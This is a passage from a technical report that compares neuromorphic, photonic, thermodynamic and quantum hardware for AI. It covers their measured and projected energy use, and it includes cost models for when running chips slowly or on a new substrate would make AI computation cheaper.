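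The Loihi figures also leave out the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back, which would need about seven more chips. An earlier estimate based on a single chip was 59 millijoules per token, about a seventh of what the full system used. That gap is a reason to be cautious about estimates for neuromorphic systems that nobody has yet assembled.

One such estimate comes from Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*. They retrained the same model so that small values became zero, which removed about 80% of the arithmetic in the part that runs on Loihi 2. Average accuracy on their tests fell from 41.9 to 39.7. From the earlier measurements, they project 75 millijoules per token, an improvement of 5.4 times. The projection assumes the time each chip needs shrinks in proportion to the arithmetic, and they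 haven't run the new version on the hardware. The measured model has 370 million parameters, although Richter and colleagues describe the Loihi system as running a billion-parameter model.

Loihi 2 does better on tasks where little happens most of the time. *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) describes a network that detects machine faults from sound. It beat the benchmark's baseline on all three accuracy measures and used 126 times less dynamic energy (the energy used on top of idle power) than an NVIDIA V100S, a much older GPU than the H100. For a sensor that is always on, however, total power matters more than the dynamic part. The 16-chip board drew 16 watts when idle, and running the network added only about 0.15 watts. The network would fit on one chip, which is projected to draw 1.9 watts in total, still nearly all of it idle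 power.

Hardware that uses less energy isn't always faster. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) compares Loihi 2 with a GPU on rebuilding an image from as few patterns as possible. Loihi 2 used substantially less dynamic energy in every comparison, but the GPU was generally faster, often by a large margin.

### Running a model and training one

The results for language models look less impressive after accounting for each model's size. The first row below is the calculated example for one user and includes only the reading of weights.

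| Hardware | Weights, billions | Joules per token | Joules per token and billion weights | What the energy covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, calculated | 70 | 2.8 | 0.04 | Reading weights |
| Groq | 70 | 1–3 | 0.01–0.04 | Not specified |
| NorthPole | 8 | 1 | 0.12 | Six whole servers |
| NorthPole | 3 | 0.02 | 0.008 | Cards only |
| Loihi 2 | 0.37 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 24 chips |

The rows measure different things, so the table isn't a basis for ranking the machines. But Loihi 2 is so far above the others that the choice of boundary is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

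None of these results concerns training, where the von Neumann bottleneck is much less severe. A chip training a language model processes thousands of tokens together, so it uses each weight many times per read, as a chip does when processing a prompt. GPUs and TPUs with HBM therefore remain well suited to training. Cerebras also designed its wafer for training, with external memory for models that don't fit on it. The Groq chip and NorthPole only run finished models, and IBM needed ordinary GPUs to prepare the model in its test.

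Training is especially hard for analog arrays because it requires many tiny changes to the weights. If a change is smaller than the error in setting a cell, the array may lose it.

Loihi 2 can train small networks by itself. In *All On-Board* (2026), it learned to balance a pole on a moving cart in a simulation that also ran on the chip. Training took over 1,000 times less energy than on a conventional processor, according to probes on the chip. A V100S GPU with standard software also used about 1,000 times more energy than Loihi 2, but GPUs are poorly suited to tasks with so little parallel work. Balancing a pole takes a tiny network, and training a language model would require moving far more data between chips.

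## Can light, thermal noise or quantum states do the computing for AI?

Chips such as NorthPole and Loihi 2 move memory closer to arithmetic, but they still represent numbers with electric charge. Other machines use the brightness of light, the random jitter of a warm circuit or the states of a quantum system. Perkowitz places most unconventional hardware at the proof-of-principle or pre-commercial stage. Optical processors are the furthest along, since they have run complete neural networks.

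### Multiplying with light

The simplest optical multiplier dims a beam. The beam's brightness represents an input, and a modulator lets through a fraction of the light proportional to the weight. A photodetector adds up the light that reaches it. For the earlier layer with weights 3 and 2 and inputs 4 and 5, beams of 4 and 5 microwatts could pass through modulators that transmit 30% and 20%. The detector then receives 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2 microwatts, which stands for 22. Brightness can't be negative, so designers usually represent negative values by subtracting one detector's reading from another's.

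An interferometer can do the same job. It splits a beam between two paths, delays the light in one and recombines them at a second splitter. If the delay is a phase angle φ, a fraction cos²(φ/2) of the light leaves through one exit and the rest through the other. A delay of 60 degrees gives a weight of 0.75. Engineers set the delay with a phase shifter, often a tiny heater. *Silicon Photonic Phase Shifters and Their Applications* describes an early experiment in which Shen and colleagues connected 56 interferometers in a mesh, which multiplied a list of inputs by a matrix as the light passed through. They used it to recognise spoken vowels.

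Multiplying with light doesn't require charging a wire each time, so it avoids the CV² loss of electronic circuits. It is also fast. The photonics company Lightelligence says in *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine* that its 64-by-64 optical multiplier takes 150 picoseconds.

### Size and loss

*A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) simulated three optical designs together with the electronics they need. Each design runs into a different limit as the matrix grows.

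One design gives each input its own colour of light and uses tiny ring-shaped waveguides, each tuned to one colour, as weights. Each ring needs a frequency band about ten times as wide as the signal, so at 10 billion samples a second, 40 inputs would fill the 4-terahertz band commonly used for optical communication.

A crossbar splits every beam among all the outputs and then merges the beams again, losing light at both stages. With N inputs and N outputs, only 1/N² of an input's light reaches any one output, or 1/4,096 for a 64-by-64 matrix. If the weights are stored in a compact phase-change material, each input would need about 140 milliwatts of laser light at a billion samples a second, by the paper's formula. On-chip lasers typically deliver less than 100 milliwatts.

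In a mesh of interferometers with N inputs, light passes through up to N + 1 splitters in a row, and each absorbs or scatters 5–7% of it. With 100 inputs, between 1/200 and 1/1,100 of the light survives, before the mesh divides it among the outputs. The paper gives an upper size of 800 by 800. At a loss of 5% per splitter, less than one part in 10¹⁸ of the light would survive in a mesh that large, so the splitters would need to lose much less light.

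Optical parts are also bulky. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume 900 square micrometres for a compact phase shifter that keeps its setting without power. With one shifter per weight, the 70 billion weights of a large language model would cover 63 square metres of chip. Because photons are difficult to store, a practical optical processor has to keep reloading its weights from electronic memory, so it still faces the von Neumann bottleneck when it serves one user at a time.

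### Getting in and out of the light

Like an electronic analog array, an optical processor needs converters to turn digital inputs into voltages and results back into bits. In an optical processor, each voltage sets the brightness of a light beam, and a photodetector and an amplifier turn the output light into an electrical signal strong enough to convert.

Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues use component figures that, at 10 billion samples a second and 8 bits, work out to about 4 picojoules per sample for the first converter, 3 for the amplifier and 13 for the second converter. In a 100-by-100 multiplier, those 20 picojoules are spread over 200 operations, or 0.1 picojoules each. Even if the lasers and weights used no energy, the electronics would limit the processor to about 10 trillion operations per joule, or 15 trillion with the most favourable components. NVIDIA's Rubin chip already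 achieves 8 to 10 trillion at FP8. In the researchers' simulations, the ring design reaches at most 15 trillion, the mesh 10 trillion and the crossbar 0.4 trillion, at an accuracy comparable to 4-bit weights.

As in electronic arrays, each conversion serves more multiplications when the matrix is larger, which is why a study of optical Transformers cited by Patel and Singh found an energy benefit mainly for large models and large batches. But larger matrices also lose more light. According to the review *What is next for LLMs?*, the converters filled more than half the chip in some designs for running Transformers.

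Neural networks also need nonlinear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. These are hard to do with light because beams normally pass through each other unchanged, so one beam can't easily control another. A chip described in MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* diverts a little light to photodiodes and uses their current to act on the remaining light. Most other designs do the nonlinear step electronically, and many of them convert the result to bits and back between layers.

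### Two photonic chips from 2025

In April 2025, Nature published papers on two photonic processors integrated with ordinary silicon electronics. The American company Lightmatter built the one that runs neural networks. It combines six chips in one package and has four optical cores, each of which handles a 128-by-128 matrix.

Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports that the processor ran ResNet, which classifies images; BERT, an early language model; and a program that plays Atari games. Accuracy approached that of 32-bit digital arithmetic without retraining. According to Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, the team also used the processor to generate literary text and classify film reviews.

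Analog hardware has trouble with numbers of very different sizes. To preserve accuracy, Lightmatter groups numbers into blocks and divides each block by its largest value, so that the numbers fill the range the hardware can represent. It also amplifies the analog result before converting it to bits, which lets the converter detect smaller differences but risks cutting off the largest values. Its processor has about a million photonic components, and dedicated circuits have to stabilise each one against temperature changes.

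The processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, less than 60% of the H100's efficiency at FP16. The comparison is rough because each block of numbers shares one scale in Lightmatter's format, whereas every FP16 number has its own. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues give a figure of 9.8 trillion operations per joule for IBM's Hermes, an analog chip that multiplies electronically in phase-change memory. They also note that Lightmatter uses light only to distribute the inputs, while electronic circuits do the weighting and adding. Lightmatter's processor is good evidence that a partly optical processor can run real networks accurately, but not that light reduces the energy needed for multiplication.

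The four cores together hold 65,536 weights. Running a 70-billion-weight model would require loading new weights into them more than a million times for each token or batch of tokens.

Lightelligence's chip, PACE, encodes inputs as light or darkness and multiplies them in a 64-by-64 array of modulators. Electronics compare each result with a threshold to produce a new pattern of 0s and 1s, which goes back through the array, and the cycle repeats until the pattern settles. This solves optimisation problems such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) reports a time of 3 nanoseconds per cycle. If the optical multiplication took the 150 picoseconds listed on the company's product page, it would account for about a twentieth of that time.

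Reports disagree about what the chip's 500-fold improvement is measured against. Dumé says the chip can solve an Ising problem, a standard kind of optimisation problem, in 5 nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. But 5 nanoseconds is less than two cycles, so it is probably the time for one step and not a complete solution. Scimex's *Computer chips that process at the speed of light* describes the improvement as one over small optical circuits or single components, which would not show how the chip compares with GPUs.

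### Microsoft's analog optical computer

A third machine avoids most conversions by repeating the whole calculation in analog form. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft prototype with 16 tiny lamps, a liquid-crystal panel and 16 photodetectors. Lenses spread each lamp's light along one row of the panel, where the brightness of each patch represents a weight. Other lenses collect each column's light on one detector. Analog electronics apply the nonlinear function and set the lamps for the next round.

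For a neural network, each round of about 20 nanoseconds computes

new state = α × state + β × W × tanh(state) + input

where W holds the weights, α and β are constants, and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The input includes a learned constant. The machine repeats this until the state stops changing, and only then converts it to bits. If noise disturbs the state, the next rounds pull it back towards the same answer, which makes the design more tolerant of noise than a chain of separate layers.

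The machine holds 256 weights, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small networks in turn. It classified handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and its answers agreed with a digital simulation 99.8% of the time. But an ordinary computer first reduced each 784-pixel image to 16 numbers, which takes 12,544 weights, so the optical part of the 256-weight system held only about 2% of the network's weights. The machine's state settled in about 180 nanoseconds, but the team measured it for 6.4 microseconds to average out the noise.

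Kalinin and colleagues project an efficiency of 500 trillion operations per joule at 8 bits, over 100 times that of the GPUs they compare it with and 50 to 60 times that of a Rubin chip. They calculated this for a machine with 100 million weights, 25 optical modules and a speed about 16 million times that of the prototype. Its parts would have to work at 2 gigahertz, but the present lamps reach 200 megahertz. Microsoft's design might reach the projected efficiency before conventional chips do, but that efficiency is less than half of what Ho and colleagues consider possible for conventional chips at FP8.

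It would also suit only some models. Kalinin and colleagues expect to need up to 1,000 modules for 2 billion weights, so a model with 70 billion weights could take up to 35,000. They train the network on a digital simulation of the machine, and the simulation runs about nine times slower than an equivalent ordinary network.

### Newer optical machines, and training

Lumai says its Iris Nova server, announced in April 2026, runs language models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Its optics work in three dimensions, as Microsoft's do. Electronics360's *Optical computing system runs billion-parameter LLMs in real time* (2026) reports the company's claim of up to 90% lower energy use. If independent tests confirm this, it would be the most important result in the field so far. But the server combines optics with digital processors, and such a hybrid can run a model of any size if the digital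 processors do enough of the computing. A convincing test would measure the whole server's energy per token at a stated accuracy and batch size, against a current GPU. Lumai recommends its technology for processing prompts, which fits the rule that optics need many multiplications per conversion.

Published laboratory devices are far smaller. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes an optical crossbar with nine inputs and three outputs that researchers can program from PyTorch, a standard AI software library. A chip described in *LightIN* multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with about 6 bits of precision and uses 1.9 picojoules for each multiplication and addition. A Rubin chip running at peak speed in FP8 uses roughly an eighth of that energy.

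AAAS's *Introducing LightGen, a chip for ultra-fast, ultra-efficient generative AI* (2025) describes a chip that keeps signals in optical form, which would avoid converting them to electronic form between layers. It reports that the chip is orders of magnitude faster and more efficient than electronics at generative tasks. That comparison depends on whether the electronic system ran the best model for the task or an imitation of the optical one.

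Training on optical hardware is possible for small networks. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* reports a device that can adjust its weights up to 60 billion times a second and that learned to classify 112-by-112-pixel images. It performs 120 billion operations a second, about 1/8,000 of an H100's speed at FP16. Training a large model would need much higher precision, as it does on electronic analog arrays. Lightmatter says the energy used by optical computing rises exponentially with precision.

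Optics may work best when used for only part of a network. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues ran the first layer of an image classifier on a photonic multiplier and the later layers on an IBM analog chip. The first layer reuses a few weights many times, whereas the later layers need far more memory. The combination was 97.7% accurate, about one percentage point less than a digital version.

### Optical links

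An optical link only carries bits between ordinary electronic chips, which is much easier than doing arithmetic with light. In a simple link, the receiver just has to distinguish bright from dark, so it doesn't need an 8-bit converter. Light also travels through a fibre with little loss, whereas a longer electrical wire has more capacitance to charge.

Patel and Singh list several products, including Lightmatter's Passage, which carries 114 trillion bits a second. At that rate, transferring the 70 billion one-byte weights of the earlier example would take about 5 milliseconds. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel back Ayar Labs, which makes optical connections for chips. Celestial AI uses light to connect processors to memory elsewhere. heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently* reports that Intel and NVIDIA compute electronically and use light to exchange data.

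Lightmatter now concentrates on optical links. The company argues that data movement would limit efficiency even if arithmetic used almost no energy. According to Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next*, investors valued the company at $4.4 billion in 2024, and it showed four racks of production hardware a year later. Optical links could make large AI systems faster and save energy without changing the processors, which remain irreversible, parallel von Neumann machines.

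### Letting a noisy circuit settle

The electrons in a warm circuit move randomly, so its voltages fluctuate. On a node with a capacitance of a tenth of a femtofarad, this thermal noise is about 6 millivolts. Ordinary chips use a signal of about 0.7 volts, which makes this noise negligible. A thermodynamic computer instead uses the noise as a source of random numbers.

Suppose an engineer couples several circuits so that their voltages, written as a list x, have the energy

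E(x) = ½ xᵀAx − bᵀx

The couplings set the matrix A, and the inputs set the list b. Noise makes the voltages fluctuate, while the circuit pulls them back towards low energy. At equilibrium, each combination of voltages occurs with a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT). For this energy, that distribution is a bell curve centred on the solution to the linear equations Ax = b, so the average voltages give x.

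For example, the circuit could represent the equations 2x₁ + x₂ = 3 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 3. Both voltages would fluctuate around 1, the solution for both x₁ and x₂, and how they vary together gives the inverse of A. Each reading is also a random sample from the bell curve, and some AI methods need such samples to estimate how uncertain an answer is.

If the fluctuations are as large as the answer, averaging them out to reach 1% accuracy takes about 10,000 independent readings. Thermodynamic computers are therefore better suited to tasks that need random samples anyway.

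Normal Computing, an American company, has built such a machine. *Thermodynamic computing system for AI applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2025) describes eight electrical resonators on a circuit board, each with its own source of random current. Switched capacitors can couple every resonator to every other. The board drew samples from bell curves with eight variables and inverted 8-by-8 matrices.

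An ordinary computer can invert a matrix of that size in roughly 1,000 operations, or a trillionth of a second of an H100's peak capacity. The experiment shows that the principle works, but the claimed advantage over GPUs comes from a model of a much larger device. Scaling up is the main obstacle, because a machine that couples every pair of variables needs 28 couplings for eight variables but about 50 million for 10,000. In August 2025 the company announced that it had finished designing its first chip, CN101, and sent it for manufacture.

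### Random bits that generate images

The company Extropic works with bits instead of continuous voltages. Each circuit produces a random 0 or 1, and its neighbours influence the odds. The probability of a 1 is

1 / (1 + e^(−h))

where h adds up the circuit's own bias and the weighted values of its neighbours. At h = 0 the bit is a fair coin, and at h = 2 it is a 1 about 88% of the time. If the circuits keep updating, the whole array visits patterns with probabilities that depend on their energy, as in the continuous case. After suitable training, the likely patterns could be pictures of shirts or shoes.

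Good patterns are often separated by unlikely ones, which makes it hard for the array to move between them. If it has to cross an energy barrier of 20 kT to get from an image of a shirt to one of a shoe, only about two in a billion attempts succeed. Extropic therefore divides the task into a chain of easier steps, each of which removes some noise from the image. Diffusion models, the usual image generators, work in a similar way.

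Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, estimate that such a machine could match GPUs on Fashion-MNIST, a simple benchmark of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing, with about 10,000 times less energy. In the laboratory, they measured the circuit that produces random bits, but the 10,000-fold figure comes from simulations of the model and an energy estimate for the complete system.

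GPUs are also poorly suited to very small networks, as the H100's high energy use in the Loihi 2 comparison showed, so the advantage could shrink with larger models. Extropic has made a chip, X0, to test its random circuits, and has announced a larger one, Z1, for 2026. A measurement on a complete chip that generates images, even ones this small, would be far better evidence than the estimate.

Sampling doesn't require thermal noise. *Heuristic recurrent algorithms for photonic Ising machines* presents a way to draw the same kind of samples with any fast matrix multiplier, optical or electronic. On a programmable digital chip, each step took 63 nanoseconds for 100 variables. A thermodynamic chip therefore has to compete with digital chips that generate their own random numbers. A fast sampler would also save little energy in today's language models unless developers changed them, because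 most of the work in those models is ordinary matrix multiplication.

### Quantum gates, measurement and errors

A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and several qubits can share a joint state. Quantum gates are logically reversible because they change this state by rotations that other gates can undo. The Toffoli gate, for instance, can also act on qubits.

Reading out a quantum computer's result is irreversible. If a qubit has a 70% chance of giving 0 and a 30% chance of giving 1, measuring it gives one value and destroys the original combination of the two. Error correction is also irreversible. A quantum computer spreads one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly measures some of them to find errors. It then has to clear the results and reset the measured qubits, which removes the disorder that noise introduced.

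Google Quantum AI used 101 physical qubits to store one logical qubit, with an error of about 0.14% per cycle (*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, 2024). In such a machine, refrigeration and control electronics use far more energy than reversible gates could save. The case for quantum computers is therefore that they need fewer steps, not that they use less energy per step.

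### Loading the data

In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023), Hoefler, Häner and Troyer optimistically assume a future quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits and a gate time of 10 microseconds. If it could read one bit per qubit in that time, it would read a billion bits a second. Loading 70 billion 8-bit weights would then take more than nine minutes, whereas an H100 reads them from its memory in about 21 milliseconds. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quantum computers suit problems that need a lot of computation on little data.

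Qubits can in principle store data compactly, since the joint state of 37 qubits has more than 70 billion components. But the number of steps needed to load unrelated numbers into those components generally grows with the amount of data, and measuring the qubits afterwards returns only 37 bits.

The same problem affects the best-known quantum algorithm for linear equations, which Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd published in 2009. For suitable equations it can be exponentially faster than ordinary methods, but it assumes a quick way to load the data and leaves the answer in a quantum state. In 2018 Ewin Tang found that an ordinary algorithm for recommending products closes much of the speed gap with a quantum one if it has similarly convenient access to its data. Neural networks are hard to speed up with quantum algorithms because every weight has to be read at least once and, with a single user,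 there is little arithmetic to do per weight.

### Why a quadratic speed-up is too small

Quantum search has a more general advantage. To find one item among M candidates, an ordinary computer needs about M checks and a quantum computer about √M, but each quantum check is very slow.

Suppose a check takes 1,000 quantum gates in a row, which take 10 milliseconds on the machine that Hoefler and colleagues assume. If the same check takes 1,000 ordinary operations, an H100 at peak speed completes a trillion checks a second. The table shows how large the problem must be before the quantum computer catches up with one H100.

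| Checks the quantum computer needs | Candidates at break-even | Running time at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of M | 10²⁰ | 3 years |
| Cube root of M | 10¹⁵ | 17 minutes |
| Fourth root of M | 2 × 10¹³ | 22 seconds |

Against 1,000 H100s, the first figure rises to about 3,000 years. Hoefler and colleagues reach the same general conclusion in a more detailed comparison, finding that quadratic speed-ups won't be enough in practice and that cubic or quartic ones look much more promising. Faster gates would help, because the running time at break-even scales with the square of the gate time, but gates ten times as fast would still leave it at about 11 days against a single H100.

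Researchers have also trained small quantum circuits as if they were neural networks. McClean and colleagues showed in 2018 that in large random circuits, the gradient used to adjust the settings becomes exponentially small, so detecting it takes an enormous number of measurements. Special circuits can avoid this problem, but nobody has shown that they could replace a large language model.

Today's quantum computers are also unreliable on small optimisation problems. Kalinin and colleagues tested their optical computer on financial problems with eight variables and solved all of them, whereas quantum hardware had solved the same problems 40–60% of the time. Quantum computers might still help AI indirectly, for instance by simulating molecules to produce accurate training data. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science among the best uses of quantum computers because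 the inputs are small and the possible speed-up is exponential.

| Machine | Operation | Largest AI model shown | Energy evidence | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor | Matrix multiplication, with light distributing the inputs | ResNet and BERT | Reported for the hardware: 0.8 trillion operations per joule | Not shown |
| Microsoft's optical computer | Repeated multiplication and nonlinear steps | 4,096 optical weights | Projected: 500 trillion operations per joule | On a digital simulation |
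| Lumai's Iris Nova | Matrix multiplication in a hybrid server | 70 billion weights | Company claim: up to 90% less | Not shown |
| Lithium niobate core | Matrix multiplication | Classifier for 112-by-112-pixel images | – | Yes, for small networks |
| Normal Computing's board | Sampling and matrix inversion | None; 8-by-8 matrices | Projected for a larger device | Not shown |
| Extropic's design | Sampling of random bits | Generator of 28-by-28-pixel images, in simulation | Projected: 10,000 times less than a GPU | In simulation |
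| Quantum computers | Reversible gates, then measurement | Small experimental circuits | No saving shown for AI | Only for small circuits |

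## When would a different substrate make AI computation cheaper?

Most of the gains that developers claim for new kinds of hardware are savings of energy. But electricity is only a small part of the price of AI computation today, so a chip could use far less of it and still make computation more expensive. A simple model is enough to work out when that happens:

cost per operation = (hardware + electricity) / operations

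The cost per operation is a chip's price plus the cost of its electricity, divided by the number of operations it performs, all over its working life. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in August 2023 at $30,000 and five years of electricity at about $3,000, for a total of about $33,000. An otherwise identical chip that used no electricity would cut the cost per operation by about 9%. A chip that performed 10% more operations for the same $33,000 would cut it just as much.

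Better software can achieve more than that. Patel and Nishball (2025) report in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that H100s trained a model the size of GPT-3 57% faster in December 2024 than in January, purely because NVIDIA had improved its software.

### Prices in 2026

A GPU also needs a server, network links, a building, and equipment to supply power and remove heat. Epoch AI models a data centre whose computing equipment can draw one gigawatt, filled with NVIDIA's GB200 systems, the generation between the H100 and Rubin. It costs $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The annual cost is $8.5 billion, which includes the construction cost spread over the life of the equipment, a return for investors, and running costs. The first two rows of the table are calculated from these totals and the rates at which Epoch AI spreads purchases over time.

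| Part of the cost | Billions of dollars a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networks | 5.8 | 68% |
| Land, buildings, power and cooling equipment | 1.8 | 21% |
| Electricity | 0.6 | 7% |
| Staff, maintenance, taxes and water | 0.3 | 4% |

The electricity figure is based on a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71%, and 14% extra for cooling and other overheads. Chips that used no power would also make most of the power and cooling equipment unnecessary. Even if they eliminated every cost in the second row, including the building, the total saving would be 28%.

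Other estimates put electricity's share somewhat lower or higher. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) estimate in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that owning a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour and owning a GB200 costs $1.84. Electricity makes up 15 cents, or 4%, of the Rubin cost, assuming the 2,500 watts per GPU that NVIDIA specifies for a whole site and Epoch AI's figures for load and electricity price.

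The manufacturer Foxconn estimates that electricity for a one-gigawatt AI data center would cost $1.3 billion a year, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The investment firm Bernstein gives the same figure in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If Foxconn's construction costs are spread over time at Epoch AI's rates, electricity would be about 12% of the total annual cost.

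### A reversible chip at half speed

Suppose a reversible chip matched an H100 in price, speed and power when both ran at full speed. At half speed, it would use a quarter of the power and half the energy per operation, but the owner would need two chips to do the same work in the same time.

| | One chip at full speed | Two chips at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 700 watts | 350 watts |
| Hardware | $30,000 | $60,000 |
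| Electricity over five years | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Total | $33,000 | $61,500 |

Popular accounts often confuse power with energy per operation. In *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis*, von Hippel (2025) quotes Hannah Earley as saying that halving the clock speed means "you've reduced your energy by a factor of four". That is true of power. The article then correctly says that twice as many chips would give the same speed for half the power bill, and adds in brackets that somebody has to buy the extra chips. In this example, the extra chip costs $30,000 and saves $1,500.

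To find the break-even point, let H be the cost of the hardware and E the cost of electricity for a given amount of work at full speed. If the chips run s times slower, the owner needs s times as many of them and uses 1/s of the energy:

cost = sH + E/s

The extra hardware costs (s − 1)H. The saving on electricity is E(1 − 1/s), which equals E(s − 1)/s. The saving is larger only if

E > sH

Running at half speed would make computation cheaper only if electricity cost more than twice as much as the hardware. For the H100, electricity costs a tenth as much as the hardware.

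The same reasoning covers any other substrate. If a new machine's hardware costs m times as much per operation and it uses g times less energy, it makes computation cheaper only if

m − 1 < (E/H) × (1 − 1/g)

With E/H at 0.1, a machine that used 100 times less energy would cost no more overall only if its hardware cost at most 9.9% more per operation. Counting all the buildings, power equipment and cooling in Epoch AI's model as part of the cost of energy raises E/H to about 0.4 and the limit to about 41%. This favors the new machine, since slower chips would need more floor space.

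### If chips became cheap

Chips would have to become much cheaper before running them slowly made sense. The table holds the H100's speed and electricity use constant and changes only the price.

| Price of a chip | One at full speed, with electricity | Two at half speed, with electricity |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $33,000 | $61,500 |
| $3,000 | $6,000 | $7,500 |
| $1,500 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| $500 | $3,500 | $2,500 |

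The break-even price is a twentieth of what an H100 cost in 2023. Michael Frank told Open Philanthropy that the best balance between the overheads of reversibility and its energy savings will probably shift as reversible devices get better and cheaper.

The effective price of chips might fall that far if conventional chips stopped improving. The Splitting Infinity blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that other manufacturers would then catch up within about ten years, competition would lower prices, and owners could keep their chips for decades. If a chip used as much power as an H100, cost $6,000 and lasted 20 years, it would use $12,000 of electricity, which is exactly enough for running at half speed to break even. The author is pessimistic about reversible computing, at least on Earth, but the stagnation he predicts would improve its prospects.

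### If power were scarce

Some companies can't get more electricity at any normal price. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says that power supply limits where developers can build gigawatt-scale sites, and that 30 gigawatts would be about 90% of the United Kingdom's generating capacity.

With a fixed power supply, an owner could do twice as much work by replacing each full-speed chip with four half-speed ones. The cost would rise from $33,000 to $123,000, so the added work would cost $90,000, nearly three times as much as the same amount of work on the original chip. An owner would pay that only if the added work were worth more than $90,000 and there were no cheaper way to get power, such as building elsewhere. Half speed breaks even when electricity costs about $2 per kilowatt-hour, 20 times the price that Ho and colleagues use.

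Splitting Infinity argues that the case for reversible computers is better in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to remove. Both conditions would raise E relative to H. But the post also gives a launch cost of about $3,000 per kilogram, which would make each additional slow chip more expensive too.

Conventional chips are also producing more output per megawatt. Early tests on a sample Rubin system showed 5.4 times the output per megawatt and 5 times the output per dollar of a GB200 system, though Ibarra and colleagues hadn't verified the results. A new substrate that improved output per megawatt but not output per dollar would be hard to sell.

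### If heat were the limit

Under the cost formula, computation is cheapest at the speed where hardware and electricity cost the same. When chips are expensive, that speed can be higher than the chip's full speed. For a reversible chip with the H100's figures, it is about three times full speed. Each chip would then draw 7 kilowatts, and the owner's main problem would be removing the heat.

This suggests a better use for reversible logic. Von Hippel mentions that cooler chips can sit closer together. Suppose a package can get rid of 700 watts. It could hold one layer of logic at full speed, or four layers at half speed with 175 watts each, and the four layers would do twice as much work. Four conventional layers at a fixed voltage would have to run at a quarter of full speed and would do no more work than one. (Lowering their voltage would help, as it does in any conventional chip.)

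The extra layers might be fairly cheap. Epoch AI estimates that logic makes up 13–14% of the component costs of AI chips, while memory makes up 63%. If the price of an H100 were divided the same way, a layer of logic would add about $4,000.

| Package | Hardware | Electricity | Work done | Cost per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer at full speed | $30,000 | $3,000 | 1 | $33,000 |
| Four layers at half speed, same memory | $42,000 | $3,000 | 2 | $22,500 |
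| Four layers at half speed, twice the memory | $60,900 | $3,000 | 2 | $31,950 |

The second row is about a third cheaper than the first, a much larger saving than free electricity would bring. But if the extra logic needs its own memory to supply it with data, the saving shrinks to 3%. So stacking would help most where a chip does a lot of arithmetic on each number it reads, as in training or large batches. The example also assumes that manufacturers can stack the layers without many defects, and that a reversible chip can match an H100 at full speed, which nothing measured so far comes close to doing.

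### Savings on arithmetic get diluted

A substrate that makes only arithmetic more efficient leaves the energy use of everything else unchanged. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs account for about 41% of the power a GB200 data centre draws at its peak. Other parts of the servers account for 22%, networking and other computing equipment for 9%, and cooling and losses in the power supply for 29%.

How a GPU's power is split between arithmetic and moving data depends on the task. If arithmetic takes half of the GPU's power, it accounts for about 20% of the site's power. The table shows how much power the whole site would save if a new substrate made arithmetic more efficient, both if nothing else changed and if cooling and supply losses shrank along with the load.

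| Arithmetic uses | Site saves, cooling unchanged | Site saves, cooling shrinks too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times less energy | 10% | 14% |
| 10 times less | 18% | 26% |
| 100 times less | 20% | 28% |

Increasing an improvement from 10-fold to 100-fold barely matters. Cutting a bill by 20% saves only 1.4% of annual costs if that bill makes up 7% of them. When a language model answers a single user, arithmetic can use less than 1% as much energy as reading the weights, so even arithmetic that used no energy would save very little.

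A cut in the price of accelerators also produces a smaller percentage cut in the cost of computation. Morgan Stanley estimates that large cloud companies will pay $55,000 for a Rubin GPU and $7.8 million for a rack of 72, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. The GPUs therefore make up about half the price of the rack. A rival accelerator that did the same work at half the price would make the rack about 25% cheaper. If servers are 60% of a site's annual cost, as in Epoch AI's model, the cost of computation would fall by about 15%.

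That is still ten times the saving from 100-fold better arithmetic. A substrate that reduced the need for expensive memory, or did more work per chip, would lower the price much more than one that only saved energy.

### From prototype to volume

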